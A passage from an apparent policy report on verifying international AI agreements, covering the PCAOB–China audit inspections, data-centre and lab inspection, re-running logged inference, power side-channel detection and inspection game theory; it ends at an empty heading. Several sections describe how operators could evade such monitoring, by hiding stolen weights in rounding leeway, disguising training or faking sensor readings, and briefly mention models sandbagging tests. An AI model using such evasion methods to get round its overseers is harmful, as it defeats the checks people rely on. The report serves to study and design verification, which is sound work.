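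Earlier negotiations achieved little. China restricted access to audit papers in 2009, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and tried a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB found that it was not getting enough access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

Congress then changed the incentives with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which banned trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In 2021 the board formally determined that China was obstructing its inspections. The board reported that the decision affected 15 audit firms, whose clients included 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion. The first trading bans could have come in 2024, and Congress later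 shortened the three-year period to two.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The parties did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request, and they described it differently.

| Issue | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The PCAOB alone chooses firms, audits and possible violations | The two sides communicate in advance to plan the work |
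| Documents | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Interviews | Direct access to everyone involved in an audit | Chinese officials take part |
| Sensitive data | No redactions; some material is view-only | Chinese laws on secrecy and data govern access and transfer |
| Reciprocity | Access to firms in China and Hong Kong | Each side can inspect in the other's country |

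The last difference is that the PCAOB's agreement with China rested on "the principle of equivalence", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022). The view-only rule covered limited data, such as information that identifies individuals. The PCAOB had used similar rules in other countries, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB signs pact with China to allow audit inspections*.

The PCAOB tested whether the agreement gave it access in practice. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks, a team more than twice the usual size, to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. It deliberately picked types of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. The inspectors began with five audits and later added three more, one of them because a firm disclosed new information on the first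 day.

The PCAOB also tested the other terms. It requested two batches of documents, one halfway through the inspection and one at the end, and received both on time. Chinese officials arranged every interview it asked for and redacted nothing, according to the board's *FACT SHEET* (2022). On 15 December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. In a PCAOB statement, its chair, Erica Williams, credited the threat of trading bans and warned that the decision was not "a clean bill of health" for the audit firms.

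In May 2023, the PCAOB reported that KPMG Huazhen had failed to gather enough evidence to support its work in all four of the audits inspected, and PricewaterhouseCoopers in three of four. The board looked at only these eight audits and chose them partly for their risk, so the failure rate can't be generalized to all Chinese audits. KPMG Huazhen alone had been the main auditor for 30 companies and contributed to 77 other audits. The board found similar numbers of problems in first inspections elsewhere.

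The findings had consequences, unlike those of many AI reviews. The board can refer possible violations to its enforcement staff, who can seek fines or ban people from future audits. A firm has a year to fix weaknesses in its quality control, and the board publishes any it doesn't fix.

### Why the audit case says little about military secrets

After years of failed negotiation, the PCAOB gained access to audit firms in China because Chinese companies risked removal from US stock exchanges, and because it had defined access in terms it could test. A government seeking to inspect a foreign AI developer could likewise make entry to its market depend on inspection, then test that access by choosing the deployments the developer had previously been least willing to show.

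But the threat works only on companies that want something the inspecting government can withhold. At least five Chinese state-owned companies planned to leave American exchanges voluntarily in 2022, and a company that leaves no longer has to satisfy the PCAOB. The threat may also have weakened since then, as United Daily News reports that only three Chinese companies listed on the two main American exchanges between January and September 2026, a 20-year low. Companies already listed still have a reason to cooperate.

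Access to unredacted audit papers is also very different from access to secrets. According to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight of registered accounting* (2022), Chinese rules make companies primarily responsible for protecting sensitive information. Companies would therefore probably help decide whether the material they gave their auditors contained state secrets. If a company kept a military contract out of the file, the PCAOB could review the entire file without seeing the contract. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong, reviewed the auditors rather than the companies, and never asked to enter a ministry or a weapons laboratory.

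This indirect approach may be useful for commercial AI. If a developer hires an independent auditor, a foreign regulator could inspect the auditor's evidence without reading the developer's code. The regulator would depend on how much the auditor had seen, as the PCAOB did.

### Inspecting data centres

The simplest proposal for AI inspection is to send inspectors to data centres, much as they visit missile bases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, suggests in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper that inspectors count chips, check them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. Governments could start almost immediately, since none of this needs new technology.

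Inspectors can count chips to check whether a declared data centre has the hardware for a large training run. But they would need logs or computer-based checks to find out what the chips are doing, which model they run or who uses it. They could therefore enforce a cap on the number of chips in a building, or a ban on certain types, much more easily than a rule about how anyone uses a model.

Sampling also works less well for AI training than for missiles, because a single secret training run could produce a model that undermines the whole agreement, while a few extra warheads matter little. If a country cheats at one of its 100 data centres, inspectors who visit ten at random have a 10% chance of visiting that one. The country can also spread the training across many smaller sites. MIRI therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards.

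Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose adding continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services. An unexplained increase could automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. They would give the work to a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. Automatic triggers are a sensible answer to the problem of challenge inspections going unused, although a host could still refuse entry.

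### Whole-laboratory inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and could question employees and examine hardware. They could see roughly what a company's head of security sees, but could not operate its systems.

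Access to a company's plans, computing records and staff would help inspectors understand its decisions as well as its machines. They might read a plan to start a training run, find the corresponding job in the computing records and ask the engineer who launched it what it was for. AI Frontiers argues that companies already record so much about their own work that they would mainly have to let inspectors read it.

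The main aim of on-site inspection is to enforce a slowdown, especially limits on AI systems that do AI research without people. Inspectors could check whether the jobs that use the most computing power serve banned research. They could also limit how long agents work alone, monitor how much computing power a company uses to run models internally, and check that no AI system starts a training run or approves a deployment by itself.

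Inspectors could also measure how much a model improves during post-training, the stage that turns a basic model into a useful product. An agreement might allow training for safety or medicine but block training that makes the model much more capable in general. This limit would be harder to enforce than a simpler rule, such as reserving a data centre for running finished models, because inspectors would have to agree on which tests to use and check that the model was not scoring below its true ability.

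AI Frontiers does not estimate how many inspectors this would take, but older cases suggest a large number. The Americans at Votkinsk needed thirty people to watch one factory for a single type of object. If each country had five leading developers and ten large data centres, putting thirty inspectors at each of these fifteen places would take 450 per country, more than four times the OPCW's inspectorate. The PCAOB's team reviewed eight audits in Hong Kong and spent about 270 person-weeks there, partly on investigations.

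AI Frontiers suggests using AI agents to search the records for possible violations, which could reduce the number of people needed. But the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on agents, and found that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident. Inspectors would have even more reason to check the results by hand, because the government being inspected might try to mislead them and an agent's mistaken accusation could cause a dispute between two nuclear powers.

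### Hidden sites, theft and military use

A country could open its famous laboratories to inspectors and do the banned work elsewhere. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could look for this by comparing sales records with the chips they find at declared sites, since very few companies make advanced chips. Satellite images and electricity use would provide further evidence. These methods should work fairly well for a huge new data centre, but less well for chips that changed hands before the records began, or if better algorithms let a country train a dangerous model with far fewer chips.

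Inspection could also help a rival steal valuable code or a model's weights. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would add little to this risk because Chinese and American spies can already get much of this material through hacking, bribery and staff who change jobs. That seems to dismiss the risk too quickly, since a company that is hard to secure against spies still has reason not to give them access to its offices and computer accounts. Theft could also undermine the inspections, because someone with stolen weights could run the model at a site the inspectors do not know about.

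Managed access might reduce this danger. Inspectors could read computing records on the company's own devices, as METR and Redwood's researchers did at OpenAI, and have no access to the weights. But each restriction would make some violations easier to hide. If AI inspections allowed the same delay as chemical weapons inspections, where the host country may take 108 hours to open a site, a company could delete or alter many logs before inspectors got in.

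A country might also withdraw, as Russia did from New START. AI Frontiers argues that the other side could then slow its rival's progress with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. These threats might discourage withdrawal, but they could also start the kind of conflict the agreement was supposed to prevent.

The proposal covers companies and their data centres rather than armed forces, so it offers no way to inspect military deployments. An inspector at Anthropic could have read every internal message and still not known how the American military was using Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not see that either. To find out, the inspector would need access to the classified network, where the prompts might reveal targets, sources and plans.

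New START shows that rivals will sometimes let inspectors into military bases, but those inspectors only had to count objects under covers. A government could perhaps show that a particular weapon had no AI hardware on board, or that a missile's launch system required a person to turn a key. It would be much harder to let inspectors judge how officers use a general-purpose model without revealing what the officers asked it, and nobody has yet devised a way to do this.

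## Technical evidence of what a data centre is running

An inspector who cannot read a ministry's prompts may still be able to check which model answered them, using evidence from the computers. The same evidence could help with commercial data centres, where inspectors can count the chips but cannot see what the chips are doing. Most of the methods still exist only as papers and small prototypes.

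### The claim to be checked

The operator of a data centre would have to claim, roughly, that the declared computers ran only the declared models, under the agreed rules, and that no significant computing went undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, breaks such a claim into four parts. The inspector has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it met the rules (for example, that the model had passed a required safety test), that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that the operator has no hidden data centres.

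An operator that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the overall chance of detection is only about as good as that check. The inspector therefore needs both to verify declared work and to account for every chip's time. The first check alone, however well it is done, could miss forbidden work that the operator didn't declare, and the second alone could miss lies about what the chips were doing.

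Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. This leaves out many deployments that a rival would care about, since a military unit might need only a few dozen chips to run a model. They think records from the chips or from network taps might cover small deployments. Power sensors probably would not, because a small deployment's power use could fall within their margin of error.

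### From a request to a re-run

Suppose a developer has declared that a data centre runs only version 7 of its model, and a customer asks the model to translate a contract. The operator records the request, the answer, the model version and the settings, including the seed (a number that determines the model's random choices).

The operator then sends the inspector a hash of the record. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file, or find a second file with the same string. The hash therefore commits the operator to the record without revealing it. If a record is short enough to guess, the operator can add random characters to it before hashing, so that the inspector cannot check guesses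 against the hash.

Some weeks later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. The operator can't rewrite a record then, because the new version would not match the original hash. The inspector has to choose after the hashes are fixed, because an operator that knew the choices in advance could make only those records accurate.

The operator has to store every record for as long as the inspector may ask for it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume about 200 bytes of traffic for each token (a word or part of a word) that a model sends. At the speeds they assume, 200,000 chips at full capacity would produce about 7 petabytes a day. They still expect storage to be a negligible share of a modern data centre's costs.

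A computer that both sides trust then re-runs the sampled requests. It passes each request and its recorded answer through the model together, and checks at each position whether the model would have chosen the recorded token. This is faster than the original work because the computer doesn't have to generate the answer one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times.

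Developers have their own security reason to build such a system. An attacker who controls a company's server could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging the traffic and re-running a random part of it on an isolated server to catch answers the model would not have given. A company that already did this for security would have much of what an inspector needs.

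### Why a re-run does not match exactly

The seed removes most of the variation between runs, but rounding still causes some. A computer rounds its result after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on factors such as the type of chip and how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to one request over 1,000 runs, although it was set to pick the most likely token every time.

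Their method measures how far the recorded answer departs from the re-run. The model gives each possible token *i* a score ℓᵢ. A common way of choosing a token is to add a random number gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T for how varied the answers should be, and take the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

The checking computer has the seed, so it can recreate every gᵢ. It subtracts the total for the recorded token from the total for the token it would have chosen. If the two tokens are the same, the difference is zero. Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01, but a difference of 3 is suspicious. The computer averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on trusted machines.

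In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens of output were enough to distinguish the declared model almost perfectly from a copy compressed to 4 bits per number. Subtler changes were harder to detect. With one 30-billion-parameter model, the method struggled to detect a small increase in sampling temperature when it had to allow for differences between two types of chip.

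Operators could make the check stricter by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek published such software with its V4 model in April 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. An inspector with identical hardware and complete settings could then require an exact match.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the operator cheated. Anthropic once had a bug that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went undetected for weeks. A re-run would have flagged those answers too. An inspector would sensibly ask for an explanation, repeat the run, and sample more entries from the same machines and dates before accusing anyone.

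Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 100 independent checks have a 63% chance of at least one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a statistical test that an inspector can apply after every answer while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. But some attacks that hid very little information in each token went undetected over 250 answers. A thief could send out a small secret at that rate, but could not steal a whole model quickly.

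### Keeping the re-run confidential

The operator will not want to give a rival its model weights or its customers' requests. Baker and colleagues suggest running the check on a small group of computers that both sides help secure. The inspector supplies and guards the machines, so it knows that they run the agreed check. The operator guards the room around them and monitors everything that leaves it, which lets it confirm that the weights stay inside. Only a short result, such as "match" or "no match", comes out.

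The same machines could run safety tests on the declared model. They could also search the sampled requests for banned uses without showing them to the inspector, so a rival might be able to check even a ministry's classified prompts. However, the machines can only apply rules that a program can test, and the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. The ministry would also have to put its secrets into computers that a rival had supplied, and many ministries would refuse to do that however well they guarded the room.

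A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need for a shared computer. It proves mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the private data involved. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to produce a proof for one token from a fairly small model. At that speed, a proof for a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

### How many entries to check

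Suppose a fraction *f* of the entries in the record are false, and the re-run recognises a false entry with probability *d*. A randomly chosen entry then exposes the operator with probability *fd*, and fails to with probability 1 − *fd*. If the inspector checks *n* entries independently, the chance of catching at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

If 1% of entries are false and the re-run always detects them, the inspector needs 299 samples for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the re-run detects only half of them, the number rises to 598. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records.

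These numbers don't depend on the length of the record, so 299 samples work as well for a billion entries as for a million. Sampling is therefore a very efficient way to find widespread cheating, such as an operator routinely running a different model from the one it declared. It is much worse at finding a rare but serious act. If one entry in a million is false, the inspector needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of finding a false entry, even with a perfect re-run.

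The formula also assumes that the re-run has an independent chance of recognising each false entry, but an operator would probably falsify them all by the same method. If there is a 50% chance that the re-run can recognise that method, 598 samples give the inspector only about a 50% chance of detection. Taking more samples would hardly raise that chance, so the inspector would do better to add a different kind of test.

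### Work missing from the record

Auditors cannot find unrecorded work by sampling the record, however large the sample. If an operator uses 80% of its chips for declared work and the rest for a secret training run that it doesn't record, every entry may still be true. In that case *f*, the fraction of false entries, is zero, and sampling has no chance of detecting the secret run.

The inspector therefore also needs an account of all the computing capacity. For example, 10,000 chips running for a 30-day month provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work needed 6 million, the operator has to explain the other 1.2 million, which may have gone to idle time, repairs or undeclared work. The inspector can estimate what the declared work needed by re-running parts of it, and can use power readings to check whether chips reported as idle really were.

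The estimates will never be exact. In this example, a 5% error amounts to 360,000 chip-hours, or the monthly output of 500 chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% error could hide the work of 5,000 chips, which is enough to count as large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition. The accounts also cover only the data centres that inspectors know about, so they would still have to track chips from the factory to find hidden data centres.

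### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues identify six "layers" of verification, meaning sets of methods that could each cover the whole claim.

| Layer | What it can show | What it assumes | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Which code, model and data a chip used | Nobody has tampered with the chip or its design | Basic features on sale, but probably hackable |
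| Network taps | Whether the data moving between machines fits the declared work | The taps cover the important links, and the inspector's machines can decrypt the data | Undeveloped; the strongest versions needed redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with re-runs | Whether the chips did more work than the operator declared | The inspector can predict how much power the declared work needs | Simple sensors, but unsolved problems in the analysis |
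| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Someone is willing to report it | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through inconsistent answers | Those involved cannot all lie convincingly | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | An agency can reach people or communications involved | In use for other agreements |

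Baker and colleagues could think of a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warned that operators could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research was done. The layers are also less independent than they appear in the table. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect, so a flaw in those computers could weaken two layers at once.

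### Chips that report on themselves

Hardware attestation starts when a chip switches on and a feature called secure boot restricts it to approved system software. That software can identify the code and model the chip loads, and sign a statement about them with a secret key stored in the hardware. The inspector checks the signature with a matching public key. Such statements could show that the model a tester examined is the one other customers get.

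Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced related features under the name "confidential computing", which also protects data while a chip is processing it. In a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI used this technology to run a confidential safety evaluation.

The chips' security features are a weak basis for checks between rivals, because the operator physically possesses the chips and one side may not trust the company that made them. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's features of this type. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

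Trust in the manufacturer was still a problem in 2026. Cankaya and colleagues cite an April survey that concluded that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Attestation therefore seems much more useful for a customer checking a supplier, when both already trust Nvidia, than for the United States and China checking each other.

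### Taps on the network

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by trusting no processor. They propose a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the inspector. This prevents the operator from leaving requests out of the record, which it can do in the process described above because it makes the record itself.

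Each side checks the gateway by splitting the light in the gateway's optical fibres. The operator receives a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so it can confirm that only hashes leave, and the inspector can check that the operator has not altered the hashes. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

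The gateway is designed to stop an operator from sending the results of secret work out of the building. It can't stop the work itself, and a very short result could still get out. It is also useless if the building has another connection to the outside, so inspectors would have to search for one.

A larger weakness is that re-runs allow some leeway for rounding, which an operator could use to hide information in ordinary answers. For a service with roughly a terabyte of traffic a day, Rinberg and colleagues estimated that their checks would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Cankaya and colleagues applied the same result to 200,000 chips at full capacity, with an attacker controlling every answer, and found that the theft would take less than three days. The checks therefore seem to protect a small service well but a very large one poorly, unless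 operators adopt software that makes exact re-runs possible.

Nobody had tested the gateway in hardware when the paper appeared in 2026. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link can carry 100,000. Engineers have, however, built devices that do part of the job at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller amount for parts.

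A simpler use of the network is to limit how much data it can carry between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast links inside the group and a slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry enough data for the group to answer text requests but too little for it to join a large training run. This could enforce a ban on training with little access to the operator's secrets, but it would not show which model the chips were running or for what purpose.

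### Measuring power

The most concrete progress in 2026 was in power measurement. In September, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reported tests with a probe that measures the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, a program distinguished training from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen before. The experimenters also disguised training in four ways, and for three of these the program detected at least 99% of cases.

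Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gives the rate for the fourth as 48–88%, though an extra test raised it to at least 98%. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings the chips already produce, so collecting them added no overhead, but it had a similar problem. Kimpson reports that its method reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip but detected only 43% of cases with one disguise it had not been trained on. An operator might also fake readings from its own chips, whereas readings from an inspector's probe are harder to fake.

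Kimpson tried to detect cheating without relying on examples of it. He trained his program only on declared work, and it raised an alarm at anything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current from one H200 GPU. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

These results are impressive for a single chip running a very small model, but they may not carry over to a data centre. If 10,000 monitored chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. A single false alarm is too little evidence to establish a rate, but even a rate 100 times lower would keep a team of inspectors busy. Kimpson also did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise in response to the program.

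The method depends on an accurate recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of this recording, the program raised an alarm during 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the program can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can check for this by running a known training job to see whether it triggers the alarm, but this check did not catch every case in Kimpson's tests.

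A power reading also reveals much less about a deployment than about training. It might show that a chip the operator has declared idle is running a finished model. None of these studies tried to establish who was using a model or what they asked it to do.

### People who know

The three human layers depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Far fewer people may know about the secret use of a finished model, and that number could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

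Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise a lie, and giving them regular private meetings with inspectors. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research have nearly the opposite effect, because they keep the company informed of such contact.

Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies. But other countries may find it hard to check an agency's claims. Human sources can also expose attempts to evade the technical checks, because someone has to tamper with the chips or build a hidden data centre.

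### Prototypes

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. The technical methods are less mature, but engineers have begun building systems that combine several of them.

The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps, together with Karvonen and colleagues' method, to re-run work from a rack of H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (mid-2026) describes the pilot but gives no results. Amodo develops this technology, which may explain its optimism.

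Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up a test site with two servers of eight H100 chips each. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, an independent team will try to defeat the verification system using a plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. The field needs this kind of evidence most, because nearly all the detection rates so far come from people testing their own methods. Lucid also offers researchers free space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one cabinet there and does not guarantee that it will contain any AI chips.

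## Why a party submits to review, and when review changes its conduct

Even a perfect detector is useless to a government whose rival refuses to install it. A rival that is keeping its promises can still have good reason to refuse, because inspectors see more than what they came to check. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

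### How much inspection both sides can accept

Coe and Vaynman consider two states, one of which could secretly arm itself. Both would save money, and perhaps avoid a war, by agreeing that it won't. The agreement lasts only if monitoring meets two conditions. It must detect cheating often enough that cheating isn't worth trying. It also must not reveal so much about the inspected state's weaknesses that the other state would rather use the information to attack it or build up its own forces. If τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, the agreement needs:

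τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The minimum inspection that the inspecting state needs rises when a weapon is quick to build, would make a large difference in a war or looks like a civilian product. The maximum that the inspected state will accept falls when the inspected sites contain other secrets. If the minimum is above the maximum, no amount of inspection will satisfy both states, even though both would be better off with an agreement. If inspection revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement in this model, because the inspected state could accept any amount of inspection without risk.

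In one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still resisted the most intrusive inspections. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

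Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is plausible, but it depends on their view that the United States invaded largely to end Iraq's weapons programmes. They also report that Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay for a long time.

A party may also refuse inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without any inspections, since spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed that its military stores were nearly empty. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. An AI developer with poor safeguards could have a similar motive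 for refusing a review, even if it had broken no rule.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that careful design can solve the problem. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final arrangement gave inspectors much narrower access. At the Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

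Coe and Vaynman show that the danger of inspection arose at some point in each of three settings, which together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They don't show that it caused that share of the spending, but the cases are varied enough to suggest that the problem is common.

### Logs, weights and data-centre locations

The same tension affects the evidence that an AI reviewer might want.

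| Evidence | What it could show | What else it could reveal | A less revealing substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Who used a model, and for what | Customers, military plans, unreleased products | A program that checks the logs and reports only breaches |
| Model weights | Hidden abilities; whether the tested model is the one in use | The model itself, which a rival could copy | Tests on a computer that both sides guard |
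| Data-centre locations and chip records | Whether the declared capacity is accurate | Targets for an attack; how fast a country could expand its computing | Satellite images; totals for declared sites |

Weights are the most dangerous to share, because a rival that copies them gains the capability, and the owner can't take it back. Sharing logs is less dangerous for a company with ordinary customers than for a defence ministry, whose prompts may reveal an operation before it happens.

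The location of a large commercial data centre is often hard to keep secret. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways a government could look for one without permission, including satellite images, heat signatures and energy-use data. An owner could evade these methods by building underground, pumping the heat into a lake or putting the data centre inside a power plant. A country therefore reveals little by declaring its large commercial sites, but if it declares a hidden military site, a rival could learn where to attack.

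Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a series of routine reports on chips could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. He compares AI computing with two technologies that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study in *Dual Use Deception*, the missile silo and the fermenter. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Daley puts large AI clusters between the two, because they are easy to see but do civilian and military work on the same chips.

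### Do better tools make agreement easier?

Optimists hope that better technology will let inspectors check more while seeing less, and there is some historical support for this. Coe and Vaynman argue that an American attempt to freeze missile numbers in 1964 failed, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had made the missiles much easier to count without either country having to admit inspectors.

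But a better monitoring tool can also be better for spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) proposes judging a new technology by its effect on three things: what a state can monitor without permission, whether that state can show that it controls the information it collects, and how easily the other state can hide. AI could improve both monitoring and hiding, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

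Daley thinks better analysis could even reduce the room for agreement. Suppose a country hands over power readings from its data centres. Its rival can store them and, years later, use a stronger AI system to infer things that nobody could when they signed the agreement. A country that expects this will share less. Its rival will then be less sure that it is complying, and the rival's hawks will demand more access.

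They may also keep raising the standard of proof. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could tolerate, and Daley stresses that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

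Daley has no AI agreement to test this on, and the missile sensor shows that the spiral isn't inevitable. The tools most likely to help are those that, like the sensor, reveal only a narrow answer. A tool that collects more data could raise both the chance of detection and the danger to the inspected party.

### A simple inspection game

Once a party has accepted review, it still has to decide whether to keep its promises. Suppose a developer gains *g* from a violation that nobody detects, loses *L* if a reviewer detects it, and gets 0 if it complies. A reviewer inspects with probability *p*, and an inspection detects a violation with probability *d*. The developer's expected gain from a violation is:

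(1 − pd)g − pdL

The violation doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means:

pd ≥ g/(g + L)

With *g* = 1, *L* = 4 and *d* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the reviewer must inspect at least 40% of the time. If better logs raised *d* to 0.8, inspecting 25% of the time would be enough. If *d* were only 0.1, even constant inspection would not be enough, because *pd* could not exceed 0.1. A reviewer with very poor access therefore can't compensate by inspecting more often.

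The reviewer also has to keep inspecting after finding nothing for years, even if it is tempted to cut back, because the inspections may be the reason there is nothing to find. A fixed annual quota, like New START's, makes it harder for either side to let the inspections lapse.

The formula describes deliberate violations. A company that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't decide to stop them, though the threat of a penalty may persuade it to pay for better monitoring.

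### When the penalty is not credible

The calculation changes if the developer doubts that anyone will punish it. Let *q* be the chance that punishment follows detection, and suppose that an unpunished developer keeps its gain. Deterrence then requires:

pdq ≥ g/(g + L)

In the same example, if punishment follows only half of detected violations, the reviewing party must inspect 80% of the time. If *q* is below 0.4, even constant inspection is not enough. A reviewing party in this position should make its threat of punishment believable before it pays for more inspectors.

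The threat of a penalty is hard to believe when the penalty would also hurt whoever imposes it. A ministry that relies on one supplier's model may tolerate a breach to keep the model. Congress made the threat to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges more credible by writing the trading bans into law. The Department of War carried out a threat of this kind when it dropped Anthropic over contract terms. METR's review of internal AI use, by contrast, carried no formal penalty.

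A harsher penalty reduces the number of inspections needed. If *L* were 9 instead of 4 in the original example, an inspection rate of 20% would be enough. But a company has more reason to refuse a voluntary review that could ruin it, and a government may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty on a company it needs.

Speed matters too. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that tries to arm secretly has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. The attempt costs *k*, and success is worth *G* more than the punishment for cheating. *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out their discount for future gains, the agreement deters cheating if:

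[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the value of the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitoring catches it first. Suppose *S* = 4, *G* = 16 and *k* = 0.3. If λ is 0.1, monitoring must catch at least 25% of unsuccessful attempts in each period. If λ is 0.2, it must catch about 66%. An agreement on AI could therefore need much closer monitoring as training becomes faster. Daley makes a similar point about warning time. If inspectors discover a banned training run only after the developer has copied the finished model, they are too late to prevent it.

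### False alarms

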